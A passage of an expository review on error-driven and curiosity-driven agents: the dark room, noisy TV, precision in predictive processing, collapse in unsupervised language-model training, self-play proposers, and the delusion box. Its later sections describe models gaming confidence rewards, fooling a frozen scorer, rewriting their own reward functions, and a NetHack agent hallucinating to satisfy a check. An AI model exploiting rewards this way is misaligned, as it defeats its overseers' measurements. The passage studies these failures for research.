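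People who posted more often relied more on habit, which suggests that likes matter least to some of the heaviest users. But posting frequency accounted for only about 1% of the differences in reliance on habit. Turner and colleagues also found no relationship between their measures of learning and wellbeing, though their study may have been too small to detect one.

Neither study examined scrolling, the activity most like playing a slot machine. A feed also differs from a slot machine in ways that could explain long sessions even if randomness played no part. Another swipe takes almost no effort, the software selects posts to suit the user, and many of the posts are new. Novelty was enough to keep people exploring the random images in the maze experiment.

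Researchers could test the role of randomness by showing two groups the same posts in different orders. One group would see a post chosen to interest them after every four ordinary ones, and the other would see such posts just as often but at random. If the second group scrolled for longer, the unpredictability would be the cause, because the feeds would otherwise be the same.

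## Can an agent reduce error by changing its beliefs or attention instead of the world?

A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking water, but isn't, has a prediction error. Sun and Firestone point out that the person can remove the error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Dropping the prediction may well be easier than finding water, so an agent that cares only about error seems to have little reason to look for any.

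The agent might also give the mismatch less weight without changing its prediction or the world, for example by treating its senses as unreliable. Machines that learn their own summaries of what they observe can similarly reduce error by learning to give everything the same summary.

### When an error leads to action

In predictive processing, precision determines which of the two changes, the belief or the world. The usual rule for combining a prediction with an observation is a weighted average,

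new belief = (a × prediction + b × observation) / (a + b),

where a is the precision of the prediction and b is the precision of the observation.

Let 1 stand for "I am drinking" and 0 for "I am not". Suppose the person predicts 1 and observes 0. If the prediction's weight a is 9 and the observation's weight b is 1, the resulting belief is 0.9. The belief has barely changed, so most of the error remains, and the person can remove it by drinking. If the weights are swapped, the belief falls to 0.1. The person then correctly concludes that they are not drinking, and little error is left to drive action.

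Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, derives a more general version of this rule. In his example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from its brightness, which is on average the square of its size. The animal expects a size of 3 but senses a brightness of 2, which alone would suggest a size of 1.4. One term in the update pulls the estimate towards the expected size, another pulls it towards the sensed brightness, and each is divided by its variance. With both variances at 1, the estimate settles at about 1.6. This is much closer to 1.4 than to 3 because food of size 3 would have an average brightness of 9.

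### Klein's dilemma

Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, raises a dilemma for any theory with only predictions. The theory has to make predictions unrevisable to explain action, but revisable to explain how people learn that something is no longer worth doing. In Klein's example of contaminated water, a thirsty person should at once give up the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty". Klein builds the dilemma on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who held, as Junker and colleagues explain, that any desires can go with any beliefs.

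Sun and Firestone consider rewording the prediction. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide behaviour. A version with exceptions for unsafe water and fasts is specific enough, but if the prediction is innate, the exceptions must be innate too, and nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast. With enough exceptions, the prediction also describes how people behave without explaining why.

The weighted average shows how hard it is to find a suitable precision. Suppose the prediction starts at 1 with a weight of 9, and each hour of thirst without water counts as one observation of 0. After nine hours the belief is down to 0.5, so the person learns from a long thirst that they don't drink when thirsty. A much larger weight would prevent this, but then a warning about contaminated water would need more weight too. The warning has to work immediately, and taking the belief from 1 to 0.1 in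 a single step requires nine times the weight of the prediction.

It is also unclear why the warning should have so much weight. The warning is evidence about the water, not about whether the person will drink it. It is relevant to the prediction only because the person would rather not be ill, and that preference looks like a desire.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour a reply in which some predictions have priority over others. "I stay healthy" could then override "I drink when thirsty", which would explain why a thirsty person refuses contaminated water. But a hunger striker also acts against the prediction of staying healthy, so the theory needs another prediction with higher priority. The order of priority would then serve the same function as a ranking of desires.

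### Turning down the senses in order to move

Van de Cruys and colleagues think precise proprioceptive predictions largely solve the puzzle of when to act. Proprioception is the sense of where the body is and how it is moving. The brain sends these predictions down to the spinal cord, where reflexes move the muscles until the predictions come true.

According to *A Duet for one*, the brain has to adjust two precisions to start a movement. It raises the precision of the errors that drive the muscles and lowers the precision of incoming errors, which would otherwise show that the movement hasn't started and so cancel the prediction.

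Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated an agent that expected to push briefly. One setting controlled how far the precision of its senses fell during the push. When the setting was 6, the agent pushed as expected. When it was 2, precise sensory evidence that the agent was not moving outweighed the expectation, and the agent pushed with much less force.

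People do seem to turn down their senses when they move. It is almost impossible to tickle yourself. When people try to reproduce a force they have just felt, they press harder if they push on themselves directly than if they control a robot that does the pushing, which suggests that their own push feels weaker. Brown and colleagues note that an experimenter's touch also feels weaker if it comes up to 400 milliseconds before a movement begins. An older theory, in which the brain subtracts the sensations it expects a movement to cause, can't easily explain this, because the brain could not have predicted those touches from its command to move.

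However, these results show only that sensation is weaker during movement, not that movement requires it to be. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) say in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* that weaker sensation has an important role in both active inference and its main rival, but that only active inference requires it for movement.

Yon, Heyes and Press raise a stronger objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. Giving a prediction more weight necessarily gives the evidence less, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people reaching for an object can watch their hand and correct its movement if something disturbs it. They seem to know at the same time where the hand is and where they want it to be.

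A defender could reply that the brain turns down only the felt position of the hand and relies on sight. Limanowski and colleagues report that people can deliberately change how much weight they give to vision and to felt position. But *A Duet for one* states that the brain must weaken *all* the sensory consequences of moving, which would include the sight of the hand.

Even if the mechanism is right, it explains only how an arm moves once the brain has predicted the movement. The thirsty person's brain still needs a reason to predict reaching for the glass rather than staying in the chair, since it could make either prediction come true.

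### Stubborn predictions

Another reply is that some predictions hardly change. *The predictive brain as a stubborn scientist* (Yon, de Lange and Press, 2018) calls these predictions "stubborn". Evolution built in some of them, and the paper suggests that people learn others, since they give new evidence less weight when they think the world is stable.

One of their possible examples is the expectation that light comes from above, which makes a shaded disc look like a bump or a hollow. But *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* describes research in which contrary experience substantially shifted this expectation. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* also concludes that even expectations that experience has consistently reinforced seem open to change.

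Some recently learned expectations, by contrast, persist. Birkbeck's *Study finds our stubborn brains use past experiences* reports that learned predictions kept shaping brain activity after the world had begun to change. In *Perception of action-outcomes is shaped by life-long and contextual expectations*, participants' expectations about which way a sphere would turn after their own action influenced what they saw throughout the experiment, though that result depended on some details of the analysis. The paper also cites evidence that people keep believing what experimenters have told them about an action's results once some early evidence has supported it.

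So predictions can resist change, but researchers can't assume that the oldest or most useful ones resist it most. These studies also concern perception, and they don't show that a prediction that resists change makes anyone act. Even if a prediction of drinking never changed, Klein's example of contaminated water would still be a problem for it.

### Can people learn when to act?

Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that precision decides whether an expectation works as a goal or as a belief. They propose that people learn when to resolve an error by acting and when to resolve it by changing their minds, and that this knowledge is part of the generative model. On their view, the choice depends on how confident people are that they can bring about what they expect.

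This would explain why people sometimes drop goals they can't reach. But confidence is a poor guide to what people want. Someone can be certain that they could pour a glass of water on the floor and have no wish to do it, and someone whose friend has died may still want to see them again while knowing it is impossible.

Junker and colleagues see a risk of circularity in any account where precision changes to suit the situation. If the person adjusts it, the theory explains one agent's choices by positing a second agent inside the first. If an automatic process adjusts it, the theory has to describe that process without relying on what the person wants.

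Yon, Heyes and Press add two clinical cases. People with an addiction can feel compelled to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. These cases are difficult, but not impossible, to explain if beliefs and desires are the same thing. A brain could hold both "I will take the drug" and "I will not enjoy it", because they are different predictions. A defender of the theory would then need to explain why the first prediction is so precise when the second gives no reason for it to be.

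### Precision as an escape route

If precision can vary, an agent might reduce its errors by treating them as noise. Whether this helps depends on how the objective counts precision. For predictions that follow a bell curve, the formula for surprisal gains a logarithm once the variance can change. Apart from a constant,

cost = e²/(2v) + ½ ln v,

where e is the error and v is the variance that the agent expects. Mavor-Parker's noise-subtracting agents learned from a cost of this form, and Bogacz's objective contains the same two terms with the signs reversed, because he maximises it.

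By itself, the first term rewards an agent for expecting nothing but noise. The logarithm penalizes vague predictions. The table gives the loss for an error of 2.

| Expected variance (v) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without the logarithm | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Full cost | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

The logarithm stops the agent from bringing its loss arbitrarily close to zero by ignoring the evidence. With the logarithm included, the variance that minimizes the loss is 4, the square of the error. Bogacz shows that over many observations, the expected variance settles at the mean squared error.

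The agent also has to commit to a variance before it sees the observation, as a forecaster does. If it could choose the variance afterwards, the penalty for an error of 20 would be only 3.50, compared with 200 at a variance of 1, and even huge errors would hardly matter.

Learning still lowers the agent's loss when it can't cheat in this way. Once the variance is right, the average loss is ½ + ½ ln(mean squared error). An agent that treats the puzzle room as noise has an average loss of 0.50 per visit, and one that learns the pattern until its mean squared error is 0.01 has a loss of −1.80. But the same formula makes the dark room even more attractive, because the error there is 0 and the loss falls without limit as the agent becomes more certain. So although the logarithm stops an agent from ignoring what it sees, the agent can still lower its loss by staying where there is very little to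 see.

### Do people escape their errors this way?

Precision, the weight given to a belief or to evidence, doesn't produce wishful belief on its own. Suppose someone puts their risk of an illness at 40% and gives that belief nine times the weight of new evidence. An estimate of 30% moves them to 39%, and an estimate of 50% moves them to 41%, so they discount good and bad news equally. A wishful person would give good news more weight, so the weight would depend on what the person wants.

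Besides the placebo studies, Van de Cruys and colleagues cite two findings to argue that optimism can be useful. Most people think they are better than average at complex tasks, and research has linked depression with both greater realism and lower motivation. The first finding doesn't show that people became overconfident by discounting evidence, or that confidence made them act. The second is a correlation, so it can't show that realism reduces motivation.

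People can also keep a belief without treating the evidence as noise. Gershman (2019) discusses how people protect a central belief by blaming a secondary one. The astronomer Le Verrier died convinced that a planet called Vulcan existed, and other astronomers reported seeing it. Einstein's general relativity later removed the need for such a planet.

Such protection can be rational. Suppose you are 90% sure that a friend is loyal and, independently, 50% sure that your invitation reached them. The friend will come if both are true, and not otherwise. If the friend doesn't come, your confidence in their loyalty should fall only to 82%, but your confidence that the invitation arrived should fall to 9%. You would have given the evidence full weight, though an observer might think you were ignoring it.

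Delusions only partly fit the idea that an agent escapes error by changing its beliefs. People with schizophrenia weaken the sensations they produce themselves less than other people do, so they reproduce a force applied to them more accurately. Brown and colleagues removed this weakening from their simulated agent and made its higher-level beliefs more precise to compensate. The agent then inferred that an outside force was pushing against it, which resembles the delusion that someone else controls one's movements. This false belief arose as an explanation for sensations that the agent had given too much weight. The overconfident higher-level beliefs do resemble an escape from evidence, but the researchers built them into the agent, so the simulation can't show that patients have them.

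*Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning* tested how people learn from errors. Healthy people and people at risk of psychosis learned faster when the evidence was more reliable. People in a first episode of psychosis did not, and a model without precision weighting fitted their data best, although most of the formal model comparisons in that group were not significant. Someone who fails to adjust to reliability would overreact to noise as well as underreact to good evidence, which is a different fault from giving evidence too little weight.

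Yon, de Lange and Press suggest that if delusions of control come from stubborn predictions, new experiences alone may not correct them, and patients may first need drugs that make their beliefs more flexible. They report no trial of this hypothesis.

A person can also prevent the error from arising by avoiding information. Someone who leaves a letter with medical results unopened doesn't have to discount bad news. In predictive processing as Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues describe it, by contrast, the brain normally looks for more information when it can't readily resolve an error.

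An agent that minimizes expected free energy may avoid information or seek it, depending on what its preferences are about. Suppose a letter is equally likely to contain good or bad news, and the agent's preferences assign probability 0.50 to reading good news, 0.45 to seeing an unopened letter and 0.05 to reading bad news. Opening the letter has an average preference penalty of 1.84 and an information gain of 0.69, which is subtracted to give a score of 1.15. Leaving it shut scores 0.80, and lower is better, so the agent leaves it shut. If the preferences were about the agent's health instead of the news, opening the letter would add no penalty, because reading the result doesn't change the agent's health, and the information gain would lead the agent to open it.

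An active inference agent can therefore avoid information if its preferences are about observations, which is how designers usually write them. The theory can describe avoidance, but people may leave letters unopened for a different reason, such as to put off feeling upset. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how people rate the news and the condition it reports, and see which rating predicts who opens the letter.

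### When learned features collapse

Machines can change what counts as an error more directly than people can. Many agents, like Pathak's, predict the features that a neural network extracts from an image, not the image itself. If a designer trains the feature network and the predicting network only to minimize prediction error, the easiest solution is to give every image the same features. The predictions are then always right, but the features contain no information about the images, a failure called collapse.

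An agent with collapsed features gains nothing by going to a dark room, because every room is equally predictable to it. It gets no reward anywhere if it seeks errors, and has no reason to do anything if it avoids them.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. Suppose the feature for each room in the three-room example is the displayed number multiplied by c. Reducing c from 1 to 0.1 reduces every squared error by a factor of 100. A designer watching the error fall might think the agent had learned a great deal, when it had only scaled down its features.

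This is the same escape as a low precision. Multiplying an error by c has the same effect as dividing it by a standard deviation of 1/c, so the missing charge is again a logarithm:

cost = (c × e)²/2 − ln c.

For an error of 2, halving the features gives 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, the same total as a variance of 4 in the table. The second term grows without limit as c approaches zero, which rules out full collapse. But this term is easy to calculate only if the features preserve everything in the observation, and most networks are designed to discard much of it.

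Designers therefore usually train the features for a second task. In Pathak's agent, an inverse model had to identify the agent's actions from the features, which it could not have done if the features never changed. Another option is to require that a network can reconstruct the original image from the features. This keeps much more information, but that includes the static on a noisy TV.

A designer can also keep the features fixed, as Burda did in the agents with random features. This prevents training from collapsing the features, but also from improving them. A common compromise is to have the agent predict features produced by a slowly updated copy of the network, which training doesn't adjust directly. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the prediction error would still be zero if every observation had the same features.

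Some methods instead require each feature to vary across a set of images, and different features to carry different information. This prevents the agent from shrinking its features, but the agent can still reduce error by encoding only facts that are easy to predict. In the three rooms, a feature that recorded only which room the agent was in would vary enough to meet this requirement, and the agent could predict it perfectly without solving the puzzle.

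A good set of features should leave some things out, such as the static on a noisy TV. But if an agent stops representing the puzzle, it has created the equivalent of a dark room, and its prediction error falls in both cases. To tell them apart, a designer can freeze the features and train a separate network to recover something useful from them, such as the current number in the puzzle room. If that network does no better than guessing, the agent has lowered its error by discarding what it was supposed to learn.

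## What happens when language models are trained on their own uncertainty?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Developers often train these models to reason by rewarding answers that match a known solution. Such solutions are expensive, so several groups have tried rewarding a model for being confident or for giving consistent answers to the same problem. The model can earn that reward by getting better at the problems, but also by giving every problem the same answer, much as the networks in the previous section could reduce their error by giving every image the same features.

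### Three rewards that need no correct answers

The simplest of these rewards, entropy minimisation, is higher when the next-token distribution has lower entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token, so it is lower when the model is surer what comes next. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from giving every token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1, and it has no upper limit. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question several times, and each attempt gets 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

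None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, a particular wrong answer 45% and another wrong answer 15%. A majority vote over many attempts will favour the 45% answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate that a full round of training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, the figures change like this:

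| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured wrong answer (%) | 45 | 69 | 86 | 94 |
| Right answer (%) | 40 | 23 | 10 | 4 |
| Entropy of the answers (nats) | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Surprisal of the right answer (nats) | 0.92 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 3.18 |

The model ends up much more confident and much less accurate. Each update in real training moves the model only part of this distance, but in the same direction. If the right answer had started at 45%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 94%.

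He and colleagues call this process sharpening. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Why the training helps at first

Many models prefer the right answer more often than not even before this training, so sharpening their preferences can help a lot. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with low entropy as its only reward. It did at least as well as models trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples.

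*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model got right after training.

| Training reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
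| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results in mathematics but much better results in code, which was not part of the training.

These gains probably don't come from learning new mathematics. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps, which is far too little to teach a subject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, looked at what changes. They sorted a model's answers to a set of 500 competition problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the format that the test required:

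| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

In the first 20 steps, the model's score rose by 28 because it learned to present its answers properly, although it solved two fewer problems. By step 40 it had lost nearly all of that gain because it was getting more problems wrong. Zhang and colleagues state that the number of right answers fell from 291 to 235, but their breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. They seem to have swapped the two totals, so the number did fall, but only by about half as much as they say.

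Some researchers think that rewarding a model for low entropy takes it from too little confidence to too much. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, tend to come at points of high entropy, so the reward discourages them. In one model, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 training steps.

Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit for models already trained to follow instructions. By contrast, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvement even in models that already followed instructions well, though the largest gains were in models that had struggled to follow them.

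### How the training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,000 hard problems, rewarding it for answers that matched its own majority vote. Its accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer for almost every question.

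*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from step 846 of another run. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. All the attempts gave the same answer, 0, so they all earned the full reward.

He and colleagues compared five rewards and found that they fail in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 80 copies of a character that the model is almost sure to repeat, with an entropy of 0.01 each, lowers the average to 0.11 without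 improving the answer. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues saw a small model end up repeating one character in response to every prompt.

Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues could find. Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty remained stable, but their comparison over two passes through the data lasted only about 117 updates.

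Freezing part of the system can help or hurt training. Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by taking the majority votes once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score each response for self-certainty. Within about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. Fixed labels probably worked better than a fixed scorer because a label accepts only one answer to each problem, whereas a scorer rates any text, including text it overrates.

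Another remedy is to reward a model when its answers to a question match its answers to a rephrased version. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply in three models trained with majority voting, while its own method stayed more accurate. Rephrasing makes it harder to earn a reward by misreading one wording. It can't rule out the worst case, in which a model answers 0 to every question and is rewarded because its answers still match.

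### Why more problems make it worse

He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one test, almost all the majority votes on 32 problems were wrong, yet the model still improved on other problems. This fits the idea that the early gains come from general habits, such as formatting, rather than from the answers.

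*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of size. In its mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers. Some of the network's parameters affect only one problem, while others push all the answers the same way, such as toward 0. With N problems, each gets 1/N of the training, so its own answer takes N times as long to settle. Every problem trains the shared parameters, so they don't slow down. Any small shared preference grows while the network is still uncertain of its answers, which means probabilities between 21% and 79% if there are three votes per problem. More problems therefore give the shared preference more time to grow before the separate answers settle.

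The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F)),

where δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, F is how fast the model becomes surer of an answer at its starting confidence, and F* is the fastest that this can happen. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.3, collapse begins at about 100 problems if the model starts out giving its favoured answers a probability of 62%, and at about 38 if it gives them 55%. In the mathematical model, answers that start above 79% never collapse.

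This agrees with two earlier results. In experiments by He and colleagues, models that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse for three passes through the data by keeping only the third of the problems with the clearest majorities. Ding also tested the mechanism in a small network of the type used for language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, partly because the network's shared structure changed during training.

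### Is this a dark room?

Like an agent in a dark room, a model that answers 0 to everything has minimized its measured uncertainty and has no incentive to change. Endless repetition resembles the dark room even more closely, because a language model reads back what it has written, and a long run of one character is completely predictable input.

However, a dark-room agent avoids uncertainty by controlling what it observes, while the language model still receives new questions and learns to ignore them. The agent's predictions in the dark room are also correct, whereas a confidence reward doesn't depend on comparing the model's answer with anything outside the model. This is how entropy could fall in the first table while the right answer became more surprising. The failure is therefore closer to the collapsed features of the previous section than to a real dark room.

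### Rewarding a model for setting hard tasks

Self-play systems add the opposite pressure. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and the proposer earns more when the solver finds them difficult. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays both roles on coding tasks, and a separate program checks each task and supplies the correct answer. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the usual reward for the proposer as

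1 − (share of the solver's attempts that succeed),

provided that some attempts succeed and some fail. An impossible task earns nothing, but a nearly impossible one can earn a lot. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer does best on average with tasks that the solver gets right 26% of the time. With 64 attempts the best figure is about 6%, because even a very hard task will probably have one success.

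R-Zero, another system, rewards the proposer for uncertainty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives its formula as

1 − 2 × |share of the solver's most common answer − 1/2|.

This reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts agree, whether or not they are right. The question "Did my coin land heads?" would therefore work like a noisy TV for the proposer, earning almost the full reward although the solver can learn nothing from it.

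Checking answers with a program removes this question but doesn't solve the whole problem. In the setup described in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the program always gives the same output for the same input, so no task is truly random. But a proposer could write code that thoroughly scrambles a number and then reports whether the result is odd. The answer is correct, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling will be right about half the time, and the proposer will get a reward of about 0.5.

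R-Zero also trains its solver by majority vote, so both pressures act on one system. The solver could learn to answer "heads" every time. The proposer would then earn nothing for that question and could ask about a different coin. As with the button that replaced one puzzle with another, the proposer is not penalized for the uncertainty each new question creates. It would also keep supplying questions that leave the solver undecided, and in Ding's theory those are the ones that let a shared preference grow. But Ding's theory assumes a fixed set of problems, so this is only a suggestion.

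### Do proposers really set bad tasks?

*Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that rewarding medium difficulty often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to "fabricate artificial difficulty". It gives this as the reason for a filter that withholds the reward from badly constructed tasks. This is a direct report from people who build these systems, but a count of bad tasks with and without the filter would be stronger evidence.

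*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also withholds the reward from invalid problems. It rewards valid ones based on their structure, using problems of medium difficulty as a guide to what the solver can currently learn from. This worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate, so difficulty alone seems a poor measure of what is worth practising.

The reward may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave Absolute Zero's proposer a reward that peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. The change barely affected the model's entropy and lowered its final accuracy by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's gains probably came from other parts of that system. A proposer stuck on noise should have done more damage, though Absolute Zero's checks on its answers may have prevented it.

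Some newer designs reward a change in the solver instead of its uncertainty, which brings them closer to rewarding learning progress. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer based on where a task moves the solver, and He and colleagues describe a system, CPMobius, that rewards a "coach" for changes in a "player's" performance. The direction of the change matters because a reward for any change would still favour the coin question, which changes the solver by teaching it to say "heads".

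### Curiosity bonuses

*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) uses a curiosity bonus to train a model that answers questions about images. The model could already reason well in words but was bad at visual operations such as zooming in. Its attempts at these operations often failed, so it was likely to stop using them before it had learned to do them properly. The bonus rewards the model for using visual operations on questions where it has rarely tried them.

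Pathak's work inspired this bonus, but the bonus depends on how often the model has tried something rather than on prediction error, so a picture full of static would not increase it. Its weakness is that, on its own, it would also reward a model that zoomed in and ignored what it saw.

A method called RLP uses a reward closer to information gain. The model reads ordinary text, writes some reasoning before each prediction, and earns a reward according to how much the reasoning improves its prediction of the next token. Random text should earn no reward because reasoning can't help predict it, and neither should text that the model already predicts perfectly, because there is nothing to improve. The model also can't make the task easier by changing the text, because somebody else has already written it.

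## Are these failures a form of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. In a well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game collected points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* opens with this example and notes that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it but find it hard to define formally.

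An agent that watches a noisy TV looks like another example of reward hacking, because it collects a reward intended for exploration and hardly explores. The dark room is harder to classify because the dark-room objection is mostly about brains, which nobody designed.

### What the agent changes

Suppose a city pays a forecaster to predict traffic accurately. She could bring her error down to 0 without learning anything about traffic. She could change which inputs she gets by forecasting only for a lane that is always empty, change the environment that produces them by closing a busy road, or tamper with the system that measures her error by jamming the traffic counter so that it always reads 0.

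The failures of error-driven agents fit the same scheme.

| What the agent changes | When low error pays | When high error, or removing error, pays |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs it meets | Staying in a dark room; leaving a letter unopened | Watching a noisy TV |
| The environment | Switching off flashing lights; locking itself in a quiet room | Pressing a button that replaces a solved puzzle; tossing a coin under a cup |
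| The system that measures error | Collapsing its features; treating errors as noise; giving every question the same answer | Forgetting a skill in order to relearn it |

In the top two rows, the errors at least accurately measure how well the agent predicts what it encounters. In the bottom row, the error may fall only because the features have shrunk or because the agent is relearning something it once knew. But ordinary learning also changes the predictor, so a change inside the agent isn't a fault in itself.

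*Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "reward tampering" for manipulating the reward channel itself, which belongs in the bottom row. Language models can do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

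### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if it could alter its own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and gives the box a program. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent observes only the result. The initial program lets everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows the same picture.

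They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals and time horizons.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know at first that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that threshold is 67%.

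The goal-seeking agent counts its goal as achieved once it has made certain observations, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the box could produce those observations in 3 steps, and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the box is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much. The agent will therefore try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance the box exists.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for every correct prediction. Once it thinks the box probably exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops seeing the world. This makes its observations as predictable as they would be in a dark room, without the agent having to go anywhere.

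The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories it considered improbable, because in a deterministic world these rule out the most possibilities. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely worlds, and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After three observations, its history has probability 1/8. If it had programmed the three observations itself, they would have probability 1 and rule out nothing, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

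Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but don't prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the world, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that this agent's goal is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different goals. It also compares the box to wireheading, a term that comes from rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

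Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agents' code, so the agents can be harmed. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive, because the box already gives it the maximum reward. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because it needs to look at the world to notice threats, but looking causes prediction errors. An animal that wanted only to avoid prediction error would have the same problem in a real dark room.

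A trained agent has found something close to a delusion box. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent in the video game *NetHack* that had to reach a character called the oracle. It learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then avoided attacking nearby monsters until one looked like the oracle. The task counted as complete because the software checked only how the character looked. The agent was trained with an intrinsic reward as well as the task reward, and the intrinsic reward helped it learn the skills that the trick required. An agent trained only on the task reward did not find the trick.

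### A knowledge-seeking agent that ignores noise

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a predictable box, but random noise can hold its attention, because in a random world an observation can be improbable without ruling anything out. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says the 2011 agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument about the box also assumes that the box's programs cannot produce random observations. If they could, the agent could use the box as a noisy TV.

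Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, designed an agent that does not treat noise as information. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference with a formula for the probability that an agent gives to an observation e:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e).

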